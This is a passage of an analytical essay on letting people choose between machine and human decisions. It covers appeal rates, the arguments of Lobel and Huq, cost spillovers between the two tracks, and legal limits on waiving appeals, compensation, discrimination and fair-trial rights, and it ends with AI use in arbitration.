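The success rate of appeals is a poor measure of how many errors get corrected. Suppose two lenders each refuse 1,000 people. The first wrongly refuses 50 of them and the second 500. At each lender, 50 people appeal, mostly those with clear proof, and 40 win. Both lenders have an 80% success rate, but the first leaves 10 wrongful refusals in place and the second leaves 460.

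A low appeal rate doesn't reliably mean that people appeal only the strongest cases. In traditional Medicare, people appealed just 1.5% of refusals for medical equipment and won 64% of those appeals, while they appealed 20% of refusals for ambulance transport and won 26%. But among the large Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate (1.6%) and the lowest success rate (51%). To find the real error rate, independent experts would have to reassess a random sample of all refusals, including those nobody appealed.

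A low appeal rate also reduces the effect of appeals in the expected-cost formula. In the worked example, the break-even loss doubled from $7,900 to $15,800 if appeals corrected half the errors on both tracks. If only 12 in every 100 wrongly refused applicants appeal and half of them win, appeals correct 6% of the errors, and the break-even loss rises to about $8,400. The 6% is an average across all wrongly refused applicants, and one who is sure to appeal still has a one-in-two chance of correction.

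### Choosing a human beforehand or appealing afterwards

In the job-seeker experiment, people were 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose a hiring system if it gave them a right to human review after a rejection, and 12.9 points more likely if it let them choose a human evaluation from the start. The experiment presented both options as free and didn't mention delay or how well the review worked. In practice, people who choose a human from the start have to pay or wait even if the machine would have got their case right, whereas an appeal takes effort only after a bad result.

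When a reviewer can quickly undo a mistake, a machine decision with an appeal is often better than a human decision without one. If the program wrongly refuses 6% of good applicants and a free review corrects half of those refusals, a good applicant who always appeals has a 3% risk of being wrongly refused. A loan officer's decision without an appeal carries a 4% risk and costs $100 more. The review must correct at least a third of the program's wrongful refusals to match the officer, so the advantage disappears if the reviewer mostly follows the program.

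Some harm is beyond the reach of any appeal, however good the reviewer:

| Kind of harm | Example | Why an appeal doesn't help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical harm | A program renews a drug that the patient should have stopped taking | The patient has already taken it |
| Loss of a limited opportunity | A program rejects a tenant, and someone else gets the flat | The flat is gone |
| Harm during the wait | A program stops a benefit, and the person falls behind on rent | Back pay may arrive after an eviction |
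| A mistake nobody notices | A hiring program discards a good application | The applicant doesn't know there is anything to appeal |
| Being judged by a machine at all | A person objects to a program assessing their character | The program has already done so |

Only a choice made beforehand can protect people from these harms, and offering one isn't always practical. A bank that suspects fraud may need to freeze an account within seconds, before it could ask the customer whether a human or a machine should decide. In that case the best protection is a fast review, ideally one that gives the customer access to money for rent and food in the meantime.

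Except for the last kind of harm, choosing a human also helps only if that human makes fewer of the mistakes in question. A patient worried about a wrongful renewal gains little from a doctor who approves a long list of AI recommendations at the end of the day. They would be safer with one who reads their record and asks about side effects before looking at the AI's recommendation.

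## Whether people should be allowed to accept the risk

Someone may want a program's decision because it is quick and cheap, even if they know that the program makes more mistakes than a person and that an appeal may not correct them. Some people argue that the law should allow this choice, others that it should require a human for every significant decision, and others that it should require a machine wherever machines do better.

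### Why people might choose for themselves

Applicants know roughly what they stand to lose from a wrongful refusal, which lawmakers don't. In the worked example, on average, an applicant with $3,000 at stake would be $98 worse off if the law required a human decision, and one with $10,000 at stake would be $42 worse off if it required a machine decision. Letting both applicants choose avoids these losses, provided they know the error rates.

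In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict people's freedom to prevent harm to others, but not merely for their own good. This is a fairly good reason to let loan applicants accept the risk of error, because a wrongful refusal mostly hurts the applicant, but it doesn't justify giving bail defendants the same choice, because a wrongful release can hurt a stranger.

People already accept similar risks when they fly. Lobel points out that international rules allow aircraft to fly only 1,000 feet above one another if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on, and passengers don't seem to mind. But those passengers choose among flights that all meet a regulator's safety standard. The comparison therefore supports letting people choose a machine that meets some minimum standard, but not letting them accept any level of risk.

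Cost is another reason to let people accept the risk, because for an applicant with $60 in the bank, the alternative to a $20 machine decision may be no decision. *A Research Agenda for Justice Technology* (Tashea, 2026) puts the number of people affected by poor access to justice at 5.1 billion, with problems that range from unpaid wages to eviction. Many of them have little prospect of seeing a judge, so they would be choosing between a machine's ruling and no ruling. But a bad ruling can be worse than none, because a worker who wrongly loses a binding claim for unpaid wages can't bring it again, whereas one who never claimed may still have time to.

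### Lobel's argument against requiring a human

Lobel finds it odd that lawmakers insist on a human most firmly when the stakes are highest, because that is when avoidable errors do the most harm. She wants them to compare humans and machines not only on error rates but also on how many people each can serve, how well each can explain a decision and who is liable. Where the machine does better, she would let people demand it and would require organisations to use it. In some cases she would even forbid a human to intervene.

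She blames much of the resistance on well-known biases, such as a preference for whatever is already in place and a distrust of anything artificial. In experiments she cites, patients were willing to give up better care to have a human decide. She thinks laws that require a human to decide reinforce this distrust.

Lobel's main example is a 2023 California bill that would have required a human safety operator in every self-driving truck. The governor vetoed it, and vetoed a nearly identical bill in 2024. Lobel agrees with the vetoes because a human who can override the truck may make it less safe. She thinks the loss of drivers' jobs needs a separate response. She also criticises a California ban on AI that monitors how safely people drive. The ban applies even to drivers who volunteer to be monitored.

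Trucking is a poor comparison for loans and prescriptions because trucks can kill other road users. If the machine drives better, that is a reason to require it regardless of what the trucking company prefers. The ban on voluntary monitoring is more relevant to whether people should be allowed to accept the risk, because it stops them from using a machine they have asked for.

Lobel's argument is a good reason to let people choose a machine that makes fewer mistakes. It doesn't support letting an applicant save $100 by choosing a machine that makes more. Taken to its conclusion, it would also mean abolishing the human track wherever the machine is better on average, which would be bad for people whose cases the machine handles unusually badly. She also opposes a general right to know that AI made a decision, because she thinks disclosure can create irrational distrust. But people can't choose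 between the two tracks if they don't know which one they are on.

Her argument also depends on comparing the human and the machine correctly. She says that risk scores such as COMPAS, which courts use to predict reoffending, reduce racial bias overall. The trial in Dane County tested a different score and measured errors, not bias. Still, its estimate that the score alone would have done worse than the judge is a reason not to assume that machines are better across a whole field.

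### Huq's argument against a right to a human

Governments with authority over most of the world's population have endorsed some form of right to a human decision, according to *The right to human decision*. Huq looked for a principle that could justify such a right and concluded that none does. He considered only state decisions, mainly those made in large numbers with plenty of past data, such as welfare and bail. He excluded moral judgements, which he didn't think machines could make.

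The hardest case for his view is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. No one found the mistake until a conscientious official looked into the result. It seems obvious that people like Taylor should have a right to have such an official review their case.

Huq gives several reasons to doubt that people should have a right to a human decision. The law has never guaranteed everyone a correct decision, only a process that keeps errors acceptably rare. A right to human review would also attract people with bad cases. Reviewers can't easily tell them apart from people with good cases, like Taylor, and may give some of them benefits they shouldn't get. Huq would rather audit the system and improve its data, which helps everyone it judges. Instead of a right to a human decision, he suggests a "right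 to a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a system that avoids flawed data, meets the industry's usual standards and respects due process, privacy and equality.

Huq supports this with evidence on what happens when people override a formula. After the US Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that federal sentencing guidelines no longer bound judges, the differences between judges' sentences grew, almost doubling in some places. Probation officers who overrode risk scores made the predictions less accurate. The sentencing evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Huq partly concedes, inconsistency isn't the same as error. The probation evidence is more direct, but those officers were adding their own judgement to a score, whereas Taylor needed someone to correct a fact. An audit might have protected later applicants from the same mistake, but she needed somewhere to live, so a good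 system would have both audits and appeals.

Huq accepts that statistics suit predictions better than findings about what someone did. Suppose a program upheld every ticket from one junction because 90% of the drivers ticketed there had failed to stop. A ticketed driver who had stopped would still have to pay, so the fine would give nobody a reason to stop. Huq treats this loss of deterrence as a problem for the state, not the driver. That seems to overlook the driver's own complaint that nothing they did at the junction could have cleared them.

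Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, largely agrees with him. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he argues that many people would prefer an automated government process to a human one that treats them perfunctorily or takes years. eBay offers buyers and sellers a fully automated way to settle disputes, and customers who have used it are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. This is encouraging, but it may partly reflect that people who trade often are more likely both to have a dispute and to return. Coglianese thinks people may eventually demand a right to a machine decision.

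Neither argument rules out offering a human decision as an option. Huq rejects a right to one that the state must honour, but that doesn't mean forbidding it to people who want it. He says the demand for human review may be little more than "an aesthetic preference", but people often pay to satisfy such preferences. If an applicant pays the full cost of a loan officer and bears the consequences of the officer's mistakes, Huq's objections hardly apply. They are stronger when taxpayers fund the human decision, or when a human's mistakes harm someone else.

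His argument also makes the quality of the machine track more important. If people have no right to a human decision, their main protection is a program that has been tested and audited, and they can't do that testing themselves.

### Whether a judge must be open to judgment

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, object to some machine decisions even if the machine is better in every measurable way. They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgment in turn, which they call *role-reversibility*. A juror could one day be a defendant, which gives jurors a reason to imagine themselves in the defendant's place and makes the verdict a form of self-government. Because a program is not open to judgment in this way, they suggest that the legal system will be ready for machine judges when machines can also be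 defendants.

*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) adds that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that mercy can't be automated even in principle. According to UConn School of Law's summary, *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Brennan-Marquez was more cautious in a February 2026 lecture, arguing that mercy will be "far harder to automate" than justice because it is by definition undeserved and rules can't fully explain it.

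Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because of what it achieves, and that AI judges might achieve the same things in other ways. For example, if the worry is that judges who will never face their own rulings will be careless or harsh, testing and appeals might prevent the same faults in a program. This reply is weaker against someone who values self-government for its own sake.

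Huq replies that nobody is entitled to mercy and that courts now show little of it. But a chance of mercy is worth something even to a person who has no right to it. If a judge lets off one guilty driver in ten, a guilty driver facing a $250 fine saves $25 on average by choosing the judge. Drivers should know they are giving that up if they choose a machine's ruling within two hours instead.

The strength of the objection depends on who is deciding. It is strongest for criminal juries, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example, because a jury passes judgment in the name of the whole community. A defendant's consent therefore doesn't fully answer the objection. It is much weaker for a bank, since a loan officer doesn't govern anyone.

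Other writers also think that AI judges would affect more than the parties to a case. Paar (2026) argues that accommodating them would require radically rethinking the judiciary's place in a democracy. Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, expect AI to shift what lawyers and the public value in a court from discretionary moral judgement towards standard rules. If so, drivers who choose the program for its smaller fine could gradually weaken the kind of justice that others still want. These are predictions, and a single traffic court offering both options would provide little evidence for or against them.

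### The dignity of being heard

Many people feel that a machine reduces them to a number. Huq replies that a human can be worse. An official who judges someone in a few minutes may dislike them, and the person has to reveal their failings to a powerful stranger. He suggests that people claiming welfare, who often feel stigmatised, might find a program less humiliating. His evidence is thin, little more than dating apps and remarks by users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, who said they didn't feel judged.

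If dignity depends on how a decision feels, this disagreement is a good reason to offer a choice, because each person knows best which kind of decision they would find degrading. But some lawyers understand dignity as a limit on how the state may treat people, whatever they feel. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court relied on this idea of dignity to strike down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state would be treating the passengers as objects. The court also dismissed as unrealistic the idea that people consent to this by boarding. A loan refusal is far less grave, but a provider makes a similar assumption when it infers consent from someone leaving a default setting unchanged.

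### Machine justice for the poor

A discount for the machine will attract people with little money, so they may end up with machines while richer people pay for humans. Simshaw's *Access to A.I. Justice* describes this fear about legal help, where the poor might be stuck with inferior AI. The article also considers the opposite, that only expensive law firms will be able to use AI well, and a third possibility, that AI will change little and many people still won't be able to afford any help.

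Something like the first outcome may be happening in mental health. The Center for Justice Innovation (2026) reports that 58% of people who asked AI about their mental health didn't follow up with a human provider, and concludes that AI is replacing human care. The figure doesn't show how many of them would have seen a provider without AI. The centre also observes that AI is most likely to misread the people whom human services have long misread.

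Part of the reply to the fear of a two-tier system is that the human track poor people actually get may be bad. In Los Angeles, court staff spend about four minutes on each default judgment in a debt case. A machine track is inferior only if it makes more mistakes, or worse ones, than staff working at that pace. By that standard, people who insisted on a technician for heart monitoring would get the inferior service.

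For most legal decisions, nobody knows whether a human or a machine decision is worse. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) finds that the use of AI in British justice is well ahead of independent evidence about its effects on people. The Nation (2026) argues that AI justice will be as biased as human judges, and that companies can alter their systems in secret. Equal bias would not be a reason to prefer the judge, but secret changes would, because a system's published error rate might no longer apply after it was altered.

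Markovic (2025), in *Equal Justice and Generative AI*, predicts that AI will deepen inequality in civil courts unless trained workers help people without lawyers to use AI tools, and courts require reasonable checks of the facts and legal authorities in the types of cases that usually involve these people. Both changes need human time, so they would use up part of the saving from using AI.

Banning cheap machine decisions wouldn't give poor people access to expensive human ones, but a minimum standard of accuracy would give them some protection. A political risk would remain. Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, public schools lose the people most likely to demand improvements. Something similar could happen to a machine system that judges, journalists and legislators never use.

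### How one person's choice raises another's price

As with the lender's loan desk, people who choose the machine can make the human track more expensive for those who stay. If the human track has fixed costs F, such as offices and training, and a cost c for each case, then with n cases each one costs:

cost per case = F/n + c

With invented figures of F = $1,000,000 a year and c = $50, the cost rises as people leave:

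| Cases on the human track | Share of fixed costs | Cost per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | $50 | $100 |
| 5,000 | $200 | $250 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $1,050 |

If the price rises with the cost, each increase may drive more people away, which raises the price again. The human track could close even though thousands of people would have paid $150 for it.

People who switch from a human decision to a machine don't take into account the fixed costs they leave to others. Suppose a human decision costs $100 per case, made up of $50 for handling the case and a $50 share of the fixed costs, while the machine costs $20. If everyone pays what their track costs, the first person to switch saves $80. But the provider saves only $30, because it avoids the $50 for handling and spends $20 on the machine. The remaining people now have to pay the leaver's $50 share of the fixed costs.

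A smaller discount would solve this. If 15,000 of the 20,000 people switch, the two tracks together cost $1,550,000, which is $450,000 less than before. The provider could keep the human price at $100 and charge $70 for the machine. That would cover all its costs, nobody would pay more than before, and the $30 discount would equal the amount saved per person who switches. But a competitor that offered only the machine could undercut the provider by charging $20, so the arrangement is easier for a court or a public agency to sustain than for a lender.

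Raising a price doesn't always wrong the people who pay it. When most music fans stopped buying vinyl, they didn't owe anything to those who still wanted it. The loss matters more when people have a claim to the human option, such as seeing a judge or a doctor. Britain faced a similar problem with cash. As people switched to cards, bank branches and cash machines became harder to sustain, and a 2023 law gave the financial regulator power to protect access to cash.

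In the model, fixed costs never change, but a real provider can reduce them by moving to a smaller office or sharing reviewers with other providers. People who switch to a machine can also help those who stay with a human. If Utah's AI renewed prescriptions without a doctor's check, doctors would have more time, and other patients might wait less. That benefit would disappear if clinics cut doctors' hours by the same amount.

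### What a provider may read into a request

If few people ask for a human, a provider may start to treat the request as evidence about the person asking. Suppose 4% of a lender's borrowers default, but 8% of those who asked for a loan officer do, perhaps because people with doubtful finances hope to explain them. If the lender lowers the score of everyone who asks, good applicants will stop asking. The default rate among those who still ask might then rise to 10%, which would seem to confirm the lender's suspicion.

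Huq thinks that wealth, knowledge or social class will be better predictors of who asks for a human review than the strength of their case. He bases this on an economic theory of how people signal private information, and offers no data.

There seems to be no direct evidence that providers penalise people who ask for a human. The closest example is the employer in the ICO's review that phoned candidates to ask why they had refused an assessment, but that doesn't show it rejected any of them for refusing. A provider could largely remove the risk of a penalty by keeping the request out of the file the decision-maker sees.

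### Shared errors that nobody notices

As staff handle fewer cases, the program's mistakes may also become harder to find. Suppose the program wrongly refuses everyone who is paid weekly, which affects one applicant in 200. If staff independently check 1,000 cases, they will see about five of these applicants and may notice the pattern. If they check 100, there is a 61% chance that they will see none.

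Finding a program's faults depends less on how many people choose a human than on whether anyone checks the program's decisions. A loan officer who approves a weekly-paid applicant learns nothing about the program unless someone also runs it on that application and compares the results. A lender with 5,000 human decisions and no comparison could miss the fault for years, while one that checked 1,000 randomly chosen machine decisions would probably find it. This supports Huq's preference for audits, and it means people who prefer the machine needn't feel obliged to choose a human for the sake of others.

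The evidence for unnoticed errors is better than the evidence for penalties. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system find people guilty of fraud without human review. Staff later checked 22,427 of these findings and concluded that about 93% were wrong. We can't tell from this case how many earlier checks would have been enough, but with an error rate that high, a random sample of 20 findings would almost certainly have exposed the problem.

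## Which rights cannot be signed away

Suppose a patient pays $4 to have an AI program renew a prescription for blood pressure tablets and clicks "I accept the risk of AI error". The program makes a mistake and the patient ends up in hospital. By clicking, the patient might have agreed to let a program decide, accepted that it would sometimes be wrong, given up any appeal, or given up compensation. The law usually lets people agree to the method and to some chance of error, but it is much stricter about letting them give up appeals or compensation.

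### Agreeing to the method

In the EU, explicit consent is one of the grounds on which a company can let a program decide alone. But people can't waive a rule that protects the public by consenting. Doctronic, for example, needed Utah's permission to renew prescriptions by AI, even if its patients consented.

By clicking, the patient must also agree to how the decision is made. The wording "I accept the risk of AI error" doesn't make clear that no person will look at the request, because a doctor who uses AI can also pass on its errors. Explicit consent has to be specific, so this wording probably wouldn't be enough in the EU.

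### Accepting a known chance of error

A careful doctor will sometimes renew a prescription that turns out to harm the patient. The doctor generally owes the patient nothing, because a negligence claim requires proof that someone failed to take reasonable care. Patients bear this risk without signing anything, so a patient who accepts the error rate of a carefully built program is mostly accepting a risk they would have borne anyway.

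A customer's acceptance of an error rate doesn't excuse carelessness by the business. Under Section 65 of the UK's *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, customers don't voluntarily accept a risk merely by agreeing to or knowing about a term meant to exclude or restrict a business's liability for negligence.

Suppose a well-tested program harms 2 in every 10,000 patients, and the company discloses this. It then releases an update without testing it, and the rate rises to 6 in 10,000. Patients accepted the disclosed risk of 2 in 10,000, but not the additional 4 in 10,000 from the untested update.

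A harmed patient may not be able to tell whether the update caused their injury. If the update raised the error rate from 2 to 6 in 10,000 and prevented no errors, the chance that it caused this patient's injury is 4 in 6, or 67%. Civil courts usually ask whether negligence more likely than not caused the harm, so these statistics would help the patient. If the rate had risen only to 3 in 10,000, the chance would be 33%, and the patient would need other evidence, such as a log of what the program did with their answers.

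The meaning of "reasonable care" is less clear when a company discloses that its program is less accurate than a doctor. If courts hold the program to a doctor's standard, its extra errors could count as negligence despite the disclosure. If they ask only whether the company built and tested the program properly, patients bear the losses from those errors.

### Giving up an appeal

A company in the EU can't use a person's consent to make a machine decision final. Article 22(3) of the GDPR, as reproduced by Algolia, requires safeguards for decisions based on explicit consent, including "at least" the rights to have a person step in, to give one's own view and to contest the decision. These rights would be pointless if the consent that triggers them could also remove them. People can still choose not to use these rights.

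Section 1798.192 of the California Civil Code voids any contract term that waives or limits a consumer's rights under the state's privacy act, including rights to remedies and means of enforcement (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Consumers may still choose not to request information or not to opt out of the sale of their data. So a consumer may let a program decide by not opting out, but can't be bound by a promise never to opt out.

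The section refers to rights under the act, and a court would probably include the new rights on automated decisions, since the regulator made those rules under the act. A business that withholds the opt-out because it offers a human appeal would then gain nothing from a contract term removing the appeal, because the term would be void. If it refused to hear appeals, it would have no grounds for withholding the opt-out.

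The section also bans waivers of the right to sue on behalf of a group, but federal law may override this ban. BCLP's *Can companies use arbitration clauses and class action waiver provisions* says that the US Supreme Court has consistently upheld class-action waivers in arbitration agreements. A consumer might therefore keep a right but have to enforce it alone, which few people would do over a $20 decision. The state's regulator can still act, because a consumer's contract doesn't bind the regulator.

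### Giving up compensation

The leading American case on releases of liability began in 1956, when Hugo Tunkl entered a research hospital run by the University of California. He was in great pain, under sedation and probably unable to read. The admission form released the hospital from liability for its employees' negligence, provided the hospital had chosen them carefully, and cited its rates as part of the reason. In *Tunkl v. Regents of University of California* (1963), the Supreme Court of California held the release invalid because the contract affected the public interest.

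The court listed six characteristics of such contracts and said that an invalid release has some or all of them. The table shows how they apply to the $4 renewal.

| Characteristic | Does the renewal have it? |
| --- | --- |
| The business is of a type suitable for public regulation | Yes, states license people who prescribe |
| The service is very important to the public and a necessity for some | Yes, for someone running out of a heart drug |
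| The provider serves anyone who meets its standards | Yes, if it accepts any adult with an eligible prescription |
| The provider has a decisive bargaining advantage | Probably, if the patient can't see a doctor in time |
| The customer must accept a standard contract and can't pay a reasonable extra fee for protection against negligence | Yes, unless the company sells that protection |
| The customer is under the provider's control and exposed to its carelessness | Partly, since the patient relies on the program but can ask a pharmacist |

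Paying $39 for a doctor's appointment gives patients a different decision-maker. It does not protect them against a carelessly built program, although a company might argue that it lets them buy protection. Even a company that did sell such protection would still have most of the other characteristics.

The low price wouldn't help the company much either. The hospital argued that its release should at least bind charity patients, but the court replied that the hospital owed paying and non-paying patients the same care. When the hospital raised concerns about liability for experimental treatments, the court answered that patients would have to prove negligence, and that the standard of care would reflect the nature of research. A company testing a new kind of prescribing could rely on the same reasoning without a release.

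California courts have since refused to enforce releases used by landlords, childcare providers, car repairers and a bank, among others. A release matters less when a loan is wrongly refused than when someone is injured, because lenders generally have no duty to lend and the applicant may have no negligence claim to give up.

Elsewhere in the United States, an injured customer may have a harder time defeating a release. According to *Assumption of Risk in Consumer Contracts and the Distraction of Unconscionability*, a court that tests a release for unconscionability requires both a take-it-or-leave-it contract and a very high degree of unfairness. If either is missing, the court will probably enforce the release.

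Even a release that covers ordinary carelessness usually can't cover *gross negligence*, which California defines as a lack of even scant care or an extreme departure from ordinary conduct. In the Supreme Court of California's *Santa Barbara v. Super. Ct* (2007), a mother signed a release for her 14-year-old daughter, who had epilepsy, to attend a city summer camp. The girl had a mild seizure, and about an hour later she drowned in the pool after the counsellor watching her looked away for no more than 15 seconds. The court held that releases for sports and recreation generally can't excuse gross negligence, in line with most other states, but didn't decide whether the city had been grossly negligent. If a release can't excuse gross negligence at a summer camp, it is very unlikely to excuse it in a medical service.

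Releasing a program update after too little testing might be ordinary negligence, but leaving it in use for weeks after learning that it was injuring patients could well be gross negligence.

British law is simpler. Under section 65 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, no consumer contract or notice can exclude or restrict liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. This also rules out caps, such as a $200 limit. A term limiting liability for other losses, such as lost money, may still fail the Act's general fairness test. St John's Chambers' *The Consumer Rights Act 2015 and personal injury litigation* (2018) explains that a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment.

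The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will go further for injuries. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove negligence. No contract can exclude this liability. An unavoidable error isn't necessarily a defect, so the directive doesn't guarantee compensation for every wrong renewal.

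### Discrimination claims

The earlier loan notice gave a higher error rate for people with short credit histories. Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects 6% of qualified men and 12% of qualified women, and its notice gives both rates. A woman who clicked "I accept" would know her risk, but she would keep the right to sue for sex discrimination.

The main American authority is the Supreme Court's decision in *Alexander v. Gardner-Denver Co* (1974). Harrell Alexander, a Black worker at a Denver factory, lost his job in 1969, supposedly for producing too many unusable parts. He said that others had scrapped as many and that the company had discriminated against him. An arbitrator upheld the dismissal without mentioning race, and the lower courts held that the arbitrator's decision barred him from suing. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that employees can't waive in advance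 their rights under Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination.

The Court reasoned that Congress had forbidden employers to discriminate against any employee, and that people who sue over discrimination also enforce this ban for the public. Waivers would defeat that purpose, because an employer that discriminated could require one from every applicant.

Employees can give up a discrimination claim after the event, in a voluntary and knowing settlement. By then they know what happened and roughly what the claim is worth. Similarly, Britain's Equality Act 2010 makes contract terms that exclude its protections unenforceable, but lets people settle claims under certain conditions.

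*Gardner-Denver* is weaker authority on arbitration than it seems, because the Supreme Court has since abandoned its view that arbitration is poorly suited to discrimination claims. In *Gilmer v. Interstate/Johnson Lane* (1991), the Court enforced an employee's advance agreement to arbitrate an age discrimination claim, reasoning that arbitration changes who hears the claim but not the legal protection. A job applicant can therefore often waive the right to sue in court, but not the right to equal treatment.

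That right doesn't make every difference in error rates illegal. In many American cases, the woman would have to show that the program disadvantaged women overall, and the employer could try to justify using it.

### Fair-trial rights

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair and public hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. It covers civil disputes and criminal charges, and the European Court of Human Rights counts even minor traffic offences as criminal. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), the Court accepted that officials may impose traffic fines if the driver can then take the case to a proper court. By analogy, a program could probably rule first on a contested ticket if a judge could then hear the whole case.

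People can waive many of the guarantees of a fair trial. In *Sejdovic v. Italy* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights said that a waiver must be unequivocal, come with minimum safeguards that match its importance, and not conflict with any important public interest.

Doing nothing can count as a waiver, but only if the person could be expected to act. In *Håkansson and Sturesson v. Sweden* (1990), two landowners lost the right to a public hearing because Swedish law let them request one and they didn't. A driver who overlooks a box on a traffic court's website has a better argument that they did not waive a right.

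In *Pfeifer and Plankl v. Austria* (1992), a judge asked a defendant, without his lawyer present, whether he would accept trial by two judges who should have been disqualified. He agreed, but the European Court of Human Rights held the waiver invalid because he wasn't a lawyer and couldn't fully appreciate what he was giving up. A waiver might be invalid for the same reason if a court's website described the program only as "faster and cheaper".

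Pressure can also invalidate a waiver. Belgian authorities ordered a butcher accused of breaking price rules to close his shop until his trial or until he paid a settlement of 10,000 francs. He paid, which ended the case. In *Deweer v. Belgium* (1980), the Court held that he had not freely waived a trial, and thought the modest sum added to the pressure. However, offering a defendant a benefit for giving up a trial isn't always improper. In *Natsvlishvili and Togonidze v. Georgia* (2014), the Court accepted a plea bargain because the defendant had understood it and agreed voluntarily, and a judge had reviewed it.

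A driver who accepts the program's $200 fine over a possible $300 fine from the judge is probably more like the defendant who took the plea bargain than the butcher, if the court explains the choice clearly. The waiver would be much harder to defend if drivers who chose a judge lost their licence until one was free. The public-interest condition might also rule out machine trials for serious crimes, even if the defendant wanted one. The Court hasn't decided whether a program could be a "tribunal".

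### What parties can agree to in arbitration

People who choose arbitration already accept a considerable risk of error. They can choose the arbitrator, skip the hearing and, in England, exclude appeals on points of law. But they can't waive the right under English law to challenge an award for serious irregularity, and a US federal appeals court held in 2013 that parties can't waive the statutory grounds for overturning one.

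Those grounds concern how the arbitrator decided, and usually not whether the decision was right. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court said that even a "surprising, or even legally tenuous" award can stand, but it overturned the award in that case because of the arbitrator's use of AI.

A care provider claimed about C$1.2 million from a Quebec health authority. After a half-day hearing, the arbitrator dismissed the claim because the provider had missed a 90-day deadline. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that every legal source cited in the award was fictitious, including an article and three court decisions. The arbitrator said he wrote the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool for supporting sources and did not check them.

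The judge rejected the argument that the ruling on the deadline violated public policy, because a legal error doesn't justify overturning an award. But he inferred from the invented sources that the arbitrator had delegated part of the decision, and he ordered the parties to appoint a new arbitrator. He added that minor use of AI or a wrong reference wouldn't necessarily be enough.

Sookman (2026), in *AI ethics court overturns arbitration decision*, traces the ruling to the principle that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to a decision by that person. They accept the risk that the arbitrator will be wrong, but not the risk that something else will decide. This principle seems to allow parties to knowingly choose a machine. The parties in Quebec hadn't done so, and the court didn't have to consider whether they could.

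### Whether a court would enforce an award with no human arbitrator

No court appears to have enforced an award that a machine made alone, and legal writers doubt one would. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the law professor Amy Schmitz says enforcement is questionable under the Federal Arbitration Act, the main US law on arbitration, if no human signs off on the award. But she notes that the 1925 Act requires courts to enforce agreements according to their terms, and those terms could name a program as arbitrator.

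In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a customer of a computer game company accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his case. A federal court dismissed his challenge to the award in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, partly because the dispute was worth less than $75,000, so it did not rule on the use of AI. David Horton, another law professor, doubts that an invented citation alone would overturn an award in the United States. An American court might therefore have let the Quebec award stand.

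California has passed a stricter law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part" of their decision-making to generative AI. It also requires them to tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the case record. The law makes no exception for parties who agree to delegation, and the section doesn't cover what happens to an award that breaks the rule.

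The law could affect the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, which drafts awards for a human to revise. In January, Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) concluded that arbitrations based in California couldn't use the service if the bill passed without changes. After the bill passed, Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) left open whether party consent and human review would satisfy such laws. WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026) also described the line between assistance and delegation as unsettled.

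The bill appears to have two gaps. It covers only AI that can generate content such as text or images, so a simple program that calculates a refund from fixed rules may fall outside it. It also applies to arbitrators, not to parties who agree to have no human arbitrator. A court might still refuse to enforce a machine's award, given that the bill's author wanted people, not algorithms, to make these decisions. Federal law could also limit the ban, because states may not interfere with the basic features of arbitration. Horton thinks this puts a categorical ban on AI at risk.

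The table gives the likely position in each place. Most entries are predictions, because there are so few cases.

| Place | AI drafts and a human decides | No human decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quebec | Enforceable if AI only assists | Probably not enforceable, though no court has considered parties who agreed to it |
| France, domestic arbitration | Probably enforceable | Not enforceable, because only a natural person can be an arbitrator |
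| England | Probably enforceable | Doubtful, because the law treats an arbitrator's authority as personal and ending at death |
| United States, federal law | Probably enforceable | Doubtful |
| California, from January 2027 | Unclear if the AI is generative | Probably not enforceable if the AI is generative |

In England, a party that knew how the arbitrator was using AI and didn't object in time may also lose the right to challenge the award.

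A machine's ruling could still bind people under ordinary contract law. The roofer and the contractor in the earlier example could agree that the contractor will pay whatever sum a program calculates, much as a buyer and seller can agree to accept a valuer's price. If the contractor refused to pay, the roofer would have to sue for breach of contract and could not use the quicker procedure for enforcing arbitration awards. Having a human arbitrator review the program's decision would often be worth the extra cost.

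### The patient who clicked "I accept"

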